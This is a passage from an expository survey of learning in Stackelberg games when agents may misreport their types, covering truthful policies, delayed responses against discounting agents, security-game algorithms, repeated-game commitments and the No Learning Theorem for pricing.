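In the poacher game, the rangers keep the 75% patrol of area 1 for type A. For type B, they patrol area 1 just over half the time, so that a type B poacher attacks area 2. This lowers the rangers' payoff against type B from 0 to about −0.005. But a type A poacher who imitates type B must now also attack area 2, where he loses 1/3 on average, so he prefers to be honest. If the two types are equally likely, the rangers earn 0.2475 on average, while the best single patrol would earn 0.

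The policy depends on the poacher continuing to act like the type he claimed to be. A type A poacher who claimed to be type B and then attacked area 1 anyway would earn about 1. The model assumes this never happens, so in practice the rangers would need some way to respond to such an attack.

Gan and colleagues note that the best truthful policy, under which no type gains by lying, always earns the principal at least as much as the best single commitment, because offering every type the same commitment is itself truthful. Sometimes it earns no more, as in the earlier Bayesian example, where the two types switch at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 because they value the outcome Up and Left at 3 and 1/3 respectively. The principal would like to offer the late type a higher p than the early type, but both types want p low when they play Right, so the late type would claim to be early. Whatever the share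 of late types, no policy with one commitment per claimed type earns the principal more than the best single commitment.

Finding the best policy is also hard. If agents were honest, the principal could quickly compute the best commitment for each type separately. Gan and colleagues prove that when agents may lie, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a share of the best possible payoff noticeably above 1/(K − 1) for K types unless P = NP, even if the agent has only three actions. For 101 types, that share is about 1%. Approximating the best truthful policy is also NP-hard, but the principal can compute it exactly in polynomial time if it may choose at random among several commitments for each claimed type. A principal that faces few types can find the best policy efficiently even without randomizing.

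All of this requires a list of possible agent types. If the agent can claim any payoff table, Birmpas and colleagues expect the best policy to be very difficult to compute.

### Making the reward for lying come late

A principal without a list of types can still discourage lying if the agent cares more about the present than about the future. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* studies an agent that discounts future payoffs, so a payoff in the next round is worth only γ times as much as the same payoff now. For example, an agent with a 10% chance of leaving the game after each round has γ = 0.9. The principal does not discount. The agent knows the principal's algorithm, so it can work out the consequences of each lie.

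Suppose the principal waits D rounds before it uses a response. A lie then cannot affect the agent's payoff until D rounds later. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything the agent can earn from that point on is worth at most

```
γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + …  =  γ^D / (1 − γ)
```

The agent will therefore never give up more than this amount in the current round. With γ = 0.9, the limit falls quickly:

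| Delay in rounds | Most the agent would give up now |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 70 | 0.006 |

To keep the limit below ε, it is enough to choose a delay of

```
D = T_γ · ln(T_γ / ε)        T_γ = 1/(1 − γ)
```

rounded up. For ε = 0.01, this gives 70 rounds if γ is 0.9, 922 if γ is 0.99 and 11,513 if γ is 0.999. The required delay grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

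In the worked game, an agent that plays Left at p = 0.25 gives up 0.5. If this one lie permanently moved the principal from p = 0.5 to p = 0.1, the agent would earn 0.4 more per round. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the total discounted gain is 3.6 if the principal reacts in the next round. If the principal reacts after 20 rounds, the gain is only 0.49, which is less than the 0.5 given up, so the agent does better by responding honestly.

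A delay does not prevent small lies. With ε = 0.01, the agent may still choose the worse action when p is between 0.495 and 0.505, because it loses at most 0.01 by doing so. The principal can protect itself by staying slightly below its estimate of the switching point, as it would against an agent that is a little careless.

Reacting slowly also adds to the principal's regret. The principal could run D copies of its learning algorithm in rotation, each using every Dth round, but this can multiply its regret by D. For a seller facing a buyer whose value never changes, the paper gives a better method. The seller tries one price, then charges a safe lower price until the delay is over. It ignores the buyer's responses to the safe price, so the buyer has no reason to refuse it. Because the buyer's response to the trial price may be slightly false, the seller keeps some of the values it would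 otherwise rule out, so each trial removes only a quarter of the range of possible values instead of half.

With γ = 0.9 and a million rounds, this takes 49 trials spread over about 5,000 rounds. After 500 rounds, the seller knows the value to within about 0.06, so most of the delay adds little regret. The total regret is of order log T + T_γ log T_γ, where the effect of the delay is an added term, not a multiplier.

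The paper also develops Clinch, an algorithm for security games that tolerates slightly false responses. Clinch relies on the fact that the principal's best commitment also minimizes the attacker's payoff. If the attacker chooses target 2 under some commitment, his payoff from it must be at least that minimum, so the best commitment covers target 2 at least as heavily. In the game with targets worth 0.5 and 1, the attacker chooses target 2 when each has coverage 1/2, and the best commitment covers it with probability 2/3. If the attacker may give false responses that lower his payoff by up to ε, the principal only has to reduce the lower bound on target 2's coverage by an amount proportional to ε.

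With n targets, Clinch finds a nearly optimal commitment in on the order of n queries, up to logarithmic factors. This is close to the fewest possible and far below the n^6.5 in Blum and colleagues' bound. Against a discounting attacker, its regret is of order n(log T + T_γ), again up to logarithmic factors.

If the principal doesn't know γ, it can run several copies of Clinch with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Copies with short delays may produce wrong estimates because of the attacker's false responses. When the estimates are inconsistent, the principal discards those from the copies with the shortest delays until the rest are consistent.

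Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, use a delay in a setting where the principal knows much less. It doesn't know its own payoff function or the agent's. In each round, the agent gets a new random private type, reports a type that may be false, and acts. The principal sees only the report and its own payoff, not the agent's action.

The delay makes the agent behave almost as if it were myopic, so the principal can learn the agent's payoffs from its reports. Since the scale of a payoff function doesn't affect the agent's choices, the method represents each type's payoffs as a direction and narrows down the possibilities with a search similar to bisection. A single report doesn't show which type's payoffs it reflects, so the method searches for all the types together and then works out which results belong together to form complete payoff functions. After that, the principal is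 optimistic about its own payoff but cautious about the agent's incentives, because its estimates of the agent's payoffs may contain errors.

The regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, as it does with honest agents of random types. The guarantee still requires the agent to discount the future and to report a type in every round.

### Agents as patient as the principal

If the agent doesn't discount, a delay gives it no reason to be honest, because a later reward is worth just as much to it as an earlier one. The benchmark also changes, because a principal that knows a patient agent's payoffs may earn more than the Stackelberg value by committing to a plan for the whole game, with rewards and punishments.

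*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) shows how to find nearly optimal plans of this kind. It uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In a single round, the principal can't earn more than 1, because the agent always defects. Over many rounds, the principal can threaten to defect in every later round if the agent departs from the plan, which would leave the agent with 1 per round. The agent will therefore accept any plan that gives it at least 1 on average.

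Under the best such plan, the agent always cooperates, while the principal defects in two thirds of the rounds and cooperates in the rest. The agent earns 1 on average and the principal 4.33. The agent's bad rounds come first and its good ones last, so it always has something to lose by disobeying. In the worked game, the best long-term plan earns the principal 2.5, no more than the even mixture does.

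A principal that doesn't know the agent's payoffs can't tell how large the rewards must be or which threats will work. Collina and colleagues describe a simple repeated pricing game in which a principal that has to learn the buyer's payoffs always earns strictly less than one that already knows them. The buyer in that game is fully myopic, so the shortfall comes from the principal's ignorance, not from lying. A strict shortfall can be small, as it is for the cautious search in the worked game.

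A stronger negative result applies to patient buyers. If a buyer's value never changes and he is as patient as the seller, the seller cannot earn more on average by adjusting prices over time than by charging the best single-round price in every round. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) call this the No Learning Theorem in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*.

Suppose the buyer values the good at either 1 or 0.4, with equal probability, and the game lasts ten rounds. A fixed price of 1 earns the seller 5 on average. The seller might instead start at 1 and drop the price to 0.4 for the other nine rounds if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the good at 1 will then refuse, because he saves 0.6 in each of those nine rounds, so the seller earns 3.6 whichever value the buyer has.

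A patient buyer can imitate a buyer with any other value in every round. Any pricing plan therefore amounts to a menu of options, each offering the good in some share of rounds for some average payment. No such menu earns the seller more on average than the best single price.

Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an exception. They study dynamic Bayesian Stackelberg games, in which nature draws the agent's type once and it never changes. The principal commits at the start to a policy that can depend on the agent's past responses. Both players discount the future equally. They call learning effective if the best such policy earns the principal more than the best fixed commitment.

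Agents may have no reason to mislead the principal when the types want different things. Suppose a firm offers a worker the morning or the evening shift each day and earns 1 if the worker accepts. Half of all workers gain 1 from the morning shift and lose 2 from the evening shift, and the other half have the opposite preferences. No fixed commitment, even a random mixture of shifts, attracts both types, so the firm earns at most 0.5 per day on average. If the firm instead offers the morning shift on the first day and switches permanently to the evening shift if the worker refuses, it earns 1 per day from the second day on. Neither type gains by pretending to be the other. By contrast, a buyer gains by appearing to value the good less if the seller then lowers the price.

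Albert and colleagues prove that, when the payoffs are random and their distribution meets a certain condition, the probability that learning is effective approaches one as the number of types grows. They also show that the best policy that learns from responses earns at least as much as a fixed policy in which the agent can state its type.

Computing the best policy is NP-hard. Albert and colleagues formulate the problem as a mixed-integer linear program and test two faster methods on standard games. Both methods come close to the best policy's payoff. The better one learns during the first k rounds and exploits what it has learned in the rest, and it runs in polynomial time for a fixed k.

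The theorem is about how often learning helps at all, and some of the improvements may be small. Pricing is difficult because every type wants the principal to mistake it for the same other type, and random payoffs lack this conflict. An attacker who wants lighter patrols may be more like the buyer than the worker. The principal also has to know every possible payoff table in advance, so it learns which type it faces rather than learning a utility function from scratch.

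Whether learning helps also depends on the principal's objective. Albert and colleagues contrast their result with work by Balseiro and co-authors, who found that a fixed policy is best for a principal that wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. Learning helps a principal that trusts its probabilities and wants to do well on average.

Finally, the principal has to be able to commit to a long-term policy. Otherwise, the agent expects it to exploit whatever it learns, which economists call the ratchet effect. A worker, for example, may hold back effort to avoid a more demanding schedule later. In the worked game, an agent that plays Right at p = 0.4 shows that it will accept 0.4, and without a commitment from the principal, it has to expect p to be at least 0.4 from then on.
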